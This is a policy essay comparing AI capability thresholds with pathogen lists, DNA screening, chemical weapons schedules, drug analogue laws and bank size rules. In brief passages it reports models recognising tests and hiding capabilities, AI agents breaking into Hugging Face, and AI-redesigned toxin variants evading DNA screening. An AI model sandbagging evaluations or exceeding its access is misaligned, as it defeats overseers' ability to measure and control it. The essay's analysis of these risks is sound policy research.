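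A novice in a laboratory may not notice an error for weeks, so reliability matters more there. If each step is 80 per cent reliable, a ten-step procedure without checks works only 11 per cent of the time.

Benchmark results can also overstate what a model does in ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real projects often lack both. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used company data to estimate that AI systems reach 80 per cent success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. These multiples are rough because the OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustments and researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Even so, anyone setting a threshold based on task length needs to specify the kind of task.

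### Crossings after release

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues made an early estimate of how much a finished model could be improved. They considered tools, better prompts, software that lets a model work in steps, methods for picking the best of several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. For each technique, they calculated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain. Most gains were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold.

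These results came from much weaker models, but recent measurements also show large gains. In July 2026, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent by retaining its reasoning and turning on compaction, without changing the weights. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times better than single agents on a cyber vulnerability benchmark. A developer that tests one agent at a time could miss this gain.

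Performance can also rise with more test-time compute, which the legal thresholds do not count. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5 per cent at low reasoning effort and 62.7 per cent at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run was the cheapest with that harness, at about $26,000 against $38,000 at low effort. A spending cap set between those two figures would therefore have excluded the weaker result and allowed the stronger one.

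Gains from separate techniques do not always add up. With the Provider Adapter, the same increase in effort raised Astra's score by less than one point because the model was already near the top of the scale. So a developer estimating the margin formula's allowance for later improvement cannot just multiply the gains from every known technique. It has to test the techniques together, and the best combination may not exist yet.

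Fine-tuning changes the weights, so customers can do it only if the developer offers it as a service or publishes the weights. After DeepSeek published the base version of V3, for example, any laboratory with enough skill and hardware could have attempted the reinforcement learning that produced R1.

A developer that hosts a model can learn about a late threshold crossing from customers' activity and then restrict the model. Once it releases the weights, it can do neither, and a technique that one user publishes will work on everyone else's copy.

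The developer therefore has to allow for many years of improvement in a single decision. Suppose that new techniques double what users can get from a fixed model each year. A hosted model that the developer retests every six months needs about a 1.4-fold allowance between tests. A model whose weights remain in use for five years needs a 32-fold allowance before release.

This example probably exaggerates the difference, because the gains from any one model should eventually run out and newer models will make old ones less attractive. Outside researchers can also study published weights and may discover a dangerous capability before criminals do, although the developer still could not recall the model.

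### A line written for a whole expert

A threshold that requires a model to do an expert's work covers many skills, which models acquire at very different times. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, while those for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter.

A test of the whole job can conceal how useful a model already is. If a job has ten stages, and a model succeeds 95 per cent of the time on nine of them but 5 per cent of the time on the tenth, it completes the job alone about 3 per cent of the time. If a person handles the tenth stage perfectly, the pair succeeds about 63 per cent of the time. The model still needs that person's help, but the person may need only one of an expert's ten skills.

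AI research in the autumn of 2026 is a real example. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents completed without help 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 35 per cent of those to launch them and 25 per cent of those to write code for running models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models with these weaknesses could not replace a whole research staff.

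Yet AI may already have caused much of the acceleration that such a threshold is meant to detect. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although people still directed the research.

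The evidence is hard to check. The 95 per cent range for the speed-up was 1.5 to 2.8, and progress was measured on Anthropic's own index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam cites two economists who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

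The finding supports Anthropic's decision to let its threshold be met either by AI replacing its research staff or by AI doubling the pace of progress. If replacing staff had been the only test, the threshold could have remained unmet while AI nearly doubled the speed of research.

OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement also doesn't require a model to replace researchers completely. A model meets it by helping as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what researchers had in 2024. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. The poll is subjective, but it can detect a model that is extremely useful despite failing at parts of the job.

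### Better elicitation, margins and retesting

Evaluators can reduce the risk of a misleadingly low score by looking for the best set-up before the main test. METR tries a model on a few practice tasks, chooses a suitable agent program and fixes spurious failures. For Sol, OpenAI also gave METR a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning. A developer could build this approach into its threshold by counting the threshold as crossed if the model reaches the specified level in any set-up available to users.

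Such a rule would produce more false alarms. If a harmless model has a 5 per cent chance of passing under each of 20 set-ups, and the results are independent, it has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once. Evaluators would need to repeat a surprising result before acting on it.

Even a careful search covers only the methods that evaluators know and have time to try. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten working days before the model's release and used five tasks. It said it was not trying to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Better tools or prompts also cannot guarantee an accurate result if a model recognises that it is being tested and hides what it can do. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

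Newman and colleagues recommend a safety margin because it can cover some of the improvements that evaluators miss. But a margin is useful only if it is larger than the uncertainty in the measurement. If serious danger began at a time horizon of 60 hours and a developer set its trigger at ten hours, the margin would be sixfold. METR's lowest estimate would put Sol just past that trigger, while its highest would put Sol far beyond the danger level. A margin on one scale also gives little protection if a different skill supplies the missing part of an attack.

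Retesting on a schedule catches improvements that users or developers make after the first test, without anyone having to predict them. It works best when developers keep some of the old tasks and conditions, because otherwise evaluators could mistake a change in the test for a change in ability. When METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks that January, its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, although the model had not changed.

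They also need harder tasks as models improve. In November, METR added much longer ones in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update's full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

Repeated tests take time and money. METR needs at least one or two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation and does not manage to test every important model. The 12 ARC-AGI-3 runs in the table cost a total of about $360,000. A developer with ten models on sale would run 40 rounds of tests a year if it retested each one every quarter.

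With a fixed schedule, users can also exploit a new technique until the next test. Developers can shorten that period by retesting whenever they add a tool, change how a product stores earlier reasoning or allow a model to run for longer. They control those changes and can test them before customers get access. To learn of techniques that outsiders invent, developers would have to monitor public research and how customers use their models, and they can see that use only on models they host.

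## Pathogen lists and the screening of DNA orders

Developers have to retest AI models because their abilities can change after release. Pathogen regulators can often use a list instead of a capability test, since a virus in a freezer stays much the same. The United States' list covers dangerous organisms and toxins, and anyone who holds an item on it has legal duties.

### How the select agent list works

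The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) regulates the possession, use and transfer of organisms and toxins that could severely threaten the health of people, animals or plants. Its list includes the toxin ricin and the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease. The list works as a trigger because a laboratory's duties depend on whether an organism or toxin is named on it.

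The federal health and agriculture departments decide what goes on the list. For threats to people, the health department must by law consider how exposure affects them, how contagious the organism is, how it spreads, and how well existing treatments and vaccines work. Officials consult experts, publish a proposal for comment, and then issue a final rule.

A laboratory must register before it works with a listed agent, and everyone with access must pass an FBI security check. The laboratory must have plans for security, safety and emergencies, get approval before it sends the agent elsewhere, and report any theft, loss or release. Agents in the top tier require stricter security. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Regulation of Select Agent and Toxin Nucleic Acids*, the rules also cover some genetic material, such as a listed virus's genome if it can produce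 infectious virus by itself inside a cell.

The law requires a review of the list every two years, according to the agriculture department's final rule in the Federal Register (2024), but a review can take much longer to produce changes. In the latest one, the health department first asked for comments in 2020, and the removal of five agents, including three species of *Brucella* bacteria, took effect in January 2025.

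The list meets the definition condition better than any AI threshold. Two inspectors examining the same sample will nearly always agree on whether it is on the list. A laboratory can look up its duties before it starts work, and a prosecutor can prove a violation without showing that anyone was in danger. The list's weakness is that it may omit dangerous items.

### The horsepox case

In 2018, researchers at the University of Alberta reported that they had made horsepox virus from DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that is not known to threaten people and may no longer exist in nature. The researchers and the American company that paid for the work hoped to turn the virus into a smallpox vaccine. Koblentz's *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* found the scientific case for the work weak and the business case even weaker,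 and warned that others could use such research to recreate the smallpox virus.

Horsepox was not on the select agent list. The security organisation NTI pointed out that American rules on "dual-use" research (research that could also help someone do harm) did not apply either, because the work was privately funded and took place in Canada. The rules would probably not have applied in a federally funded American laboratory either, because they named the recreation of an extinct or eradicated organism as a concern only for 15 listed agents. Horsepox was not among them because it does not threaten people, according to ContagionLive's *Mail-Ordering Your Way to Horsepox*. The 2024 revision of the select agent list does not appear to have added horsepox.

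Leaving horsepox off the list was reasonable if the question was whether laboratories should secure it. The danger came from what the work taught people about making a related virus, which a list that rates each organism by the harm it can do does not take into account. The list still offered some protection because it includes smallpox, so anyone who used the knowledge to make smallpox in the United States would be breaking the law, though by then the virus would exist.

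### Whether a genetic sequence reveals danger

A function-based trigger, which applies to anything that has a specified effect, whether or not it is on a list, could close this gap. It would work best if a computer could predict from a genetic sequence what the organism would do.

In 2006, a US government advisory board worried that people might soon build pathogens from their genetic sequences instead of having to obtain samples. The National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, then examined whether sequences could show which organisms belonged on the select agents list. *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) concluded that sequences could not show this.

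Select agent status depends partly on facts outside the genome, such as whether doctors have a vaccine. The biology is also hard to predict. An organism's ability to cause disease and spread depends on many genes acting together and on the host it infects, so a gene that contributes to disease in one organism may do nothing in another. Scientists could compare a new sequence with those of organisms they had already studied, but they could not reliably predict how an unfamiliar organism would behave.

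The committee thought two more modest systems were feasible. One would use sequences to decide whether an organism is close enough to a listed agent to count as that agent. This would help with altered or hybrid organisms, whose species names can be ambiguous. The other, a "yellow flag" system, would prompt laboratories to take more care with certain sequences without imposing legal duties. Both would depend on what scientists already know about existing pathogens, so they would make it clearer what the list covers but give little protection against something new.

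### Research rules move from agents to outcomes

American rules on risky research nevertheless moved towards function.

| Policy | What brings research under it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policies of 2012 and 2014 | One of 15 named agents, together with a worrying type of experiment | No longer in force |
| 2024 policy, Category 1 | An agent from a longer list, a worrying outcome, and an assessment that others could misuse the work | No longer in force |
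| Executive order of May 2025 | Dangerous changes to an infectious agent or toxin, whether or not it is on a list | In force, including a suspension of federally funded work |
| Policy of July 2026 | Any biological agent, one of seven outcomes, and possible serious harm to society | Official policy, with parts still being set up |

The 2024 policy kept the list but combined it with research outcomes, such as a new ability to suppress the immune system. It also required an expert assessment, according to the version published by Texas Tech University. A separate Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. President Trump's order came a day before the policy was due to take effect. It suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen more dangerous properties, and called for a replacement policy.

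The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), describes itself as a shift from a list-based to a "risk-based" approach. It bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or easier to spread, helping it evade vaccines or treatments, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct agent.

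The policy also has a procedure for doubtful cases. If work could lead to one of the outcomes, the researchers and their institution must assess its risks and benefits. A single independent federal body then recommends whether to fund it, normally within 90 days. If work already under way may meet the definition of dangerous research, the researchers must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. AI developers' policies rarely provide both an outside reviewer and a deadline for such cases.

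Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed such experiments, welcomed the provision for doubtful cases. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he argued that no number of lists could cover everything the life sciences might produce.

But the researcher must now predict an outcome instead of looking up a name. The policy counts an outcome as possible if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but it gives no number. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who favours stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. It also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remained on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Researchers cannot easily determine function by experiment either, because testing whether a change makes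 a virus spread more easily requires making the change, which the policy may forbid.

If someone proposed the horsepox project with federal money today, the new wording's outcome about extinct agents could cover it without any list. Reviewers would have to decide whether the project could seriously harm society, but the policy lets them count an "information hazard", which fits the worry about smallpox. The actual project used private money, so it would still escape the funding ban. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would require new legislation. The policy also leaves purely computational research alone unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person "of concern".

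Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The 2025 suspension lasts until the guidance and review system are in place. The select agent rules continue unchanged, so the government has added a function-based trigger for research funding while keeping the list for possession.

### Screening orders for DNA

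A person who wants to build a pathogen, with or without an AI model's advice, may have to buy synthetic DNA. Suppliers can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and investigate the customer if they find a match. Private companies began developing software for this in the mid-2000s, after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

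Screening guidance then made the same shift from names to functions. Federal guidance in 2010 concentrated on agents the government already regulated. The revised version defined "sequences of concern" as any that contribute to disease or toxicity, whether or not they come from a regulated agent, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. A 2024 framework for federally funded buyers postponed the change. Until 13 October 2026, suppliers only had to look for the best match to a regulated agent, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains. Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that, eleven days before the broader definition was due to apply, the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised on applying it.

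On 5 November, the White House replaced the framework. Under the new policy, recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers must verify customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

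NIST will maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. So a definition based on function becomes a list again once a supplier has to apply it thousands of times a day. This list can be much better than a list of species because it can include a dangerous gene from an organism nobody regulates. NIST can also update it without waiting for a new select agent rule. But someone still has to recognise that a sequence is dangerous before adding it.

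Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology criticised the policy's 50-nucleotide threshold because shorter orders escape screening, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). He also noted that the policy applies only to federally funded researchers. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to other buyers. Congress could close this gap with the technology suppliers already have, and doing so would not require predicting danger.

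### What AI redesign did to the screening software

Proteins with different sequences can do the same job, so software that looks for similar sequences may miss a redesigned version of a known toxin. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, tested whether screening systems would catch AI-redesigned versions of 72 hazardous proteins. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that thousands of the more than 75,000 variants escaped detection.

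The team worked with the software's makers to repair it. Afterwards, the systems caught 97 per cent of the sequences considered most dangerous, GlobalSpec reported. The variants were computer predictions, so the study did not establish how many would have worked as real proteins. A sequence that the software missed would therefore not necessarily have produced a usable toxin.

The repair is encouraging because it moved screening beyond close copies of listed items. But every variant was a reworking of a known protein, which gave the software something to compare it with. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, an expert said that predicting future synthetic proteins of concern remains a significant challenge. The National Research Council considered a similar problem infeasible to solve in 2010. A function-based trigger can cover an unlisted danger only to the extent that someone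 can predict its function.

Broader screening also produces more false alarms. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders, ten of them dangerous, and six of those ten match a listed agent. Screening against the list catches those six and flags 1 per cent of harmless orders, while screening for function catches nine and flags 3 per cent.

| Screening method | Dangerous orders caught | Harmless orders flagged |
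|---|---|---|
| Match to listed agents | 6 of 10 | About 1,000 |
| Predicted function | 9 of 10 | About 3,000 |

In this invented example, the supplier investigates about 2,000 more legitimate orders to catch three more dangerous ones. That may well be worth it if one missed order could start an epidemic, but somebody has to pay for the investigations. Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that companies that skip screening may win orders from those that screen. His company has an interest in binding rules for competitors, but the incentive he describes is real.

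### How far the comparison with AI goes

A compute threshold is easy to check but misses some dangerous models, and the select agent list has much the same strength and weakness. The protein model ESM3 is in some ways like horsepox, because it falls below the EU's threshold on training compute, which has little to do with why it might matter.

Capability thresholds are function-based and share the difficulty that the screening study exposed. Evaluators test for the routes to harm they have thought of, just as screening software looks for relatives of known hazards, so a model that helps an attacker by an unfamiliar route could pass every test. Unlike virologists, evaluators can usually measure what a model does without creating the danger they are testing for, although realistic hacking tests are an exception.

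The comparison fails because AI models change much faster than pathogens. Viruses mutate, and a new vaccine can make an old disease less threatening, but anthrax has been dangerous for as long as anyone has studied it. Regulators can therefore take years to review the list while most of it stays accurate. Between the health department's call for comments in 2020 and the removal of the five agents in January 2025, AI developers went from GPT-3 to reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1. A list of dangerous AI models that took as long to revise would consist mostly of models nobody used any more. Unlike anthrax in a freezer, an AI model can also become more dangerous after regulators have assessed it, as new tools become available.

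DNA machines and AI models also differ in how they can be controlled once sold or released. The November policy requires new benchtop DNA machines to run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A company that hosts an AI model can similarly block requests, but the rule has no ready equivalent for a model whose weights are public.

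## Chemical weapons schedules and drug analogue laws

American biosecurity rules use lists for some purposes and function-based triggers for others. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, combines both in one treaty. Its schedules name chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. Its general purpose criterion bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule. Drug laws need a similar rule for unlisted substances, because drug makers alter molecules to avoid the lists.

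### A list for inspectors and a ban based on purpose

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty. The OPCW defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) are chemical weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, research or protection against chemical weapons, and their types and quantities fit that purpose.

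The condition about quantities gives investigators something to measure, since they cannot observe intent. A few grams of nerve agent are plausible in a laboratory that tests gas masks, but several tonnes are not.

Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have little or no peaceful use and that states have developed or used mainly as weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for model UN delegates. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some industrial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk. A country may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals and must declare any site that makes more than 100 grams of them a year. India's national authority, NACWC, explains that inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds, so the authorities usually know about a site well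 before it is large enough to inspect.

The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". An entry can still cover chemicals it doesn't name. One includes sarin, soman and every other combination of the side groups it lists, so a state cannot escape its duties by swapping one listed group for another.

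The treaty's declarations lead to routine inspections, but the criterion usually has no effect until somebody makes an accusation. The OPCW (2019) reported 3,053 inspector-days in 2018 on chemical activities that the treaty permits, including some at large plants that make unscheduled chemicals. In the same year, no member state requested an investigation of alleged use or a challenge inspection, in which one state demands a search of another.

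### Novichok before and after listing

The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, tried to use one to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy who had worked for Britain. The OPCW confirmed that the poison was a Novichok, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. These agents were not on any schedule at the time, but the criterion already prohibited them as weapons because assassination is not a permitted purpose.

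The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed that October to add Novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia objected, then agreed once other states had accepted its own proposal to add further chemicals. On 27 November 2019, the member states approved both sets of changes, which added five families of compounds. Chemistry World reported that these were the first additions since the treaty took effect. Changes to the schedules need no ratification, so the listing bound every member from 7 June 2020, 180 days after the official notice. By then 27 months had passed since the attack, and Novichok weapons would have been legal throughout that time if the treaty had banned only the chemicals on its schedules.

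Listing mainly changed what governments must report. Previously, a state could make a small amount of Novichok for defensive research without declaring it as a Schedule 1 chemical. Now that amount counts towards the one-tonne limit, and inspectors can check it against the state's declaration. "OPCW can now keep tabs on these chemicals," the toxicologist Alastair Hay said after the decision, The Wire reported. Inspectors still cannot find a stock that a government hides. But if one is found, other states can show that its owner broke the declaration rules without proving what the stock was for.

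The OPCW also had to publish the structures of the chemicals it was adding, so potential attackers can learn what experts fear. Anthropic avoided this problem by keeping its list of worrying biological capabilities confidential, but outsiders cannot check it.

### "Substantially similar" drugs

Since 2008, the UN has counted 1,446 new psychoactive substances in 153 countries, according to *Genotoxic Potential of Metodesnitazene and Etodesnitazene*. That is roughly 80 a year, and many differ only slightly from drugs that are already illegal.

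American drug law has its own schedules, of which Schedule I is the strictest. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 treats unlisted "analogues" intended for human consumption as Schedule I drugs. Prosecutors generally have to prove that a substance's chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. They must also prove that its effect is substantially similar or stronger, or that the seller claimed or intended it to be.

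The Supreme Court considered the Act in 2015 in *McFadden v. United States* (text on FindLaw). Stephen McFadden had supplied a Virginia video store with "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine. He compared them to cocaine and crystal meth, but often labelled them "not for human consumption". The trial judge told the jury it could convict if McFadden knowingly distributed a substance with similar effects and intended people to consume it.

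The Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must also prove that the defendant knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They can do this by showing either that he knew the drug laws covered it, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. The justices sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the faulty instructions had affected the verdict.

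McFadden had argued that a weaker knowledge requirement would leave the Act unconstitutionally vague. The Court replied that requiring knowledge reduces vagueness, but it did not specify how similar two molecules must be. Defence lawyers supporting McFadden complained in a brief, NACDL's *McFadden v. United States* (2015), that courts used markedly different tests and that scientists had no agreed one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025), each new jury also has to weigh the technical evidence, which is expensive and produces inconsistent results. If each jury independently had an 80 per cent chance of finding a compound similar enough, two juries would disagree about it 32 per cent of the time.

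Even a list of controlled drugs gives imperfect notice. Chief Justice Roberts asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan or hydrocodone, was controlled. People take both recreationally, but only hydrocodone is controlled. He thought knowing a drug's identity should not be enough for a conviction if the defendant did not know it was controlled.

### Banning an effect

The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since May 2016, covers new drugs without comparing them with old ones. It bans producing or supplying for human consumption any substance that can have a psychoactive effect, apart from exempted substances such as alcohol and medicines. Sellers argued that it did not cover nitrous oxide and synthetic cannabinoids, but the courts ruled each time that it did.

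The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) compared conditions before and after the ban.

| Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|
| Open sale | 332 shops stopped selling the substances, and most British websites removed them or closed |
| Use among adults | Fell considerably, mainly among people aged 16 to 24 |
| Use in prisons | Remained widespread and sometimes increased |
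| Supply | Street dealers became a main source, and sales on the dark web continued |
| New substances | Continued to appear |
| Potency | Rose, as it did worldwide |
| Related deaths | Fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland |

The Home Office could not prove that the ban caused these changes because it covered the whole country at once, which left no comparison group. The evidence is strongest for open sales, which the Act targeted directly. Shops that risked losing their premises stopped selling the banned substances, but dealers continued to sell them out of sight.

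The government had also hoped to end the "cat and mouse" contest with drug designers, but new substances kept appearing. The Home Office suggests that designers still gain by staying off the older drug law's list, because its penalties are heavier, and that they may also be trying to evade the laws of other countries.

### Banning a family of molecules

Fentanyl is a painkiller 50 to 100 times more potent than morphine. In February 2018, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) temporarily put a class of related substances into Schedule I. The class includes any molecule that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of structural change, unless the law already lists it separately. In July 2025, the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) made the rule permanent. Officials may list members of the class, but a substance that fits the definition is illegal even if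 it isn't on the list. Prosecutors no longer need to persuade a jury that a drug in the class is similar to fentanyl or has similar effects.

The measured effect of the class-wide order depends heavily on which analogues are counted. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, found that law enforcement reports of fentanyl analogues not listed by name fell from 7,058 in 2016–17 to 787 in 2018–19, a drop of 89 per cent. But the DEA had listed 11 analogues by name shortly before the order, and the later figure excludes 5,065 reports of those. If the earlier figure included the same 11, the comparable later figure is 5,852, a drop of only 17 per cent. The GAO did not try to determine the cause of the drop.

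China introduced its own class-wide ban in May 2019. US seizures of fentanyl and its analogues from China fell from 352 in the 2018 fiscal year to ten in the first ten months of the 2020 fiscal year, although the decline had started before the ban. Over the same period, seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669, as criminal groups imported precursors and made more of the drug there.

The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank that opposed the American rule, claimed that the rule had failed to reduce deaths or trafficking. But overall deaths are a poor test of the rule, because most trafficking cases involve fentanyl itself, which was already illegal to traffic.

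The clearest sign of substitution is the spread of nitazenes, opioids that chemists first made in the 1950s and that differ in structure from fentanyl. Some are up to 1,000 times as potent as morphine. According to *Nitazenes*, the first to become widespread appeared on the market in 2019, a year after the American order. *Collaborative harm reduction efforts lead to the first detection of 5-cyano isotodesnitazene* attributes their emergence to restrictions on fentanyl and its derivatives, while *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* reports only an association. The weaker claim is better supported, since timing alone cannot establish the cause, but nitazenes clearly gave dealers an alternative outside the class.

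The class definition can therefore be both too broad and too narrow, as critics cited in the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) point out. It covers thousands of molecules, many of which nobody has tested or even made. Some may be harmless or medically useful. Naloxone, for instance, reverses overdoses even though it is structurally similar to a controlled opioid. The 2025 Act simplified registration for researchers, but it has no faster procedure for removing a substance that proves harmless. A 2019 bill would instead have defined the class by how a drug acts on the body's opioid receptors. That would have covered nitazenes, but also any useful medicine that works the same way.

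### Reach, notice and the AI equivalents

| Rule | What brings a substance under it | Who can tell in advance | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons schedules | Its name or listed family | Anyone who can identify it | New agents, such as Novichoks before 2020 |
| General purpose criterion | Its intended use | The owner, but often not an inspector | Weapons programmes that hide their purpose |
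| US Analogue Act | Similar structure and effect | Often nobody until a jury decides | Drugs with unfamiliar structures |
| UK psychoactive substances law | Any psychoactive effect, unless exempt | Sellers of well-known drugs, but not always chemists with a new one | Sellers who stay out of sight |
| US fentanyl class | Any of five structural changes | A chemist | Nitazenes |

Broader definitions generally cover more substances but make it less clear what is forbidden. The fentanyl class is a partial exception, since a chemist can check whether a molecule belongs to it. That clarity comes from defining the class without regard to whether its members are dangerous. The general purpose criterion is broad but still fair to owners, because they know what they intend to do with their chemicals.

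Among AI rules, the compute thresholds in European, Californian and New York law most resemble the schedules. A developer can count its training computation as a chemical plant weighs its output, and a model can fall outside the rules if it gains the same ability without using as much computation. The general purpose criterion is closest to red lines on use, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. That criterion also covers a nerve agent designed with an AI model, because the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical applies regardless of how the chemical is made.

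Capability thresholds are closer to the drug laws that depend on effects. Assessors applying Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" face much the same difficulty as juries applying "substantially similar". The Supreme Court's remedy would work badly here, because a law that punished only developers who knew their model was dangerous would reward those who avoided testing, unless it also made testing compulsory.

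The EU's AI Act comes closest to the Chemical Weapons Convention's combination of schedules and a general purpose criterion, because it has a numerical threshold and lets the European Commission designate models below it. But a developer below the threshold can in practice wait for the Commission to act, whereas the convention's criterion prohibited Novichok weapons before anyone had listed them.

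A ban based on intent also does little to address accidents. OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, so a rule modelled on the general purpose criterion would not have covered the company's conduct. To cover unlisted dangers of that kind, an AI rule has to depend on what systems can do or have done, which gives developers less certainty about when it applies.

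## Bank size thresholds and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

A bank's size can change quickly, whereas a nerve agent stays about as dangerous as it was when governments listed it. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It passed the size at which stricter American rules begin, then failed in March 2023 before several of those rules applied to it.

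### Size as a stand-in for systemic danger

A bank is systemically important if its failure would damage the rest of the financial system. Nobody can measure that potential damage directly while the bank is healthy. Size is a plausible substitute, because a larger bank usually owes more money to more people, and banks already report their assets. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress used size in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required the Federal Reserve (the Fed) to set stricter standards for banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards covered capital (the owners' funds that absorb losses), liquidity (cash and assets that a bank can sell quickly), stress tests and plans for an orderly closure.

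In 2018, Congress raised the threshold for enhanced standards to $250 billion but let the Fed apply them to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. In July of that year, the Fed also raised the threshold for its more intensive large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion. In 2019, it used the discretion Congress had given it when it sorted banks above $100 billion into four categories. According to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*, the strictest category contains the eight American banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system. SVB later entered the least strict, Category IV.

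These changes had a reasonable aim, since a $60 billion bank that takes household deposits and makes ordinary loans may pose little danger to anyone else. But they rested on the assumption that a bank of SVB's size could fail without wider consequences. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, conceded in his letter introducing the Federal Reserve's (2023) review that SVB's failure had systemic consequences "not contemplated" by the 2019 framework.

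### How SVB outgrew the phase-in

SVB's parent group grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion in assets between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the review. That is about 72 per cent a year, or a doubling every 15 months.

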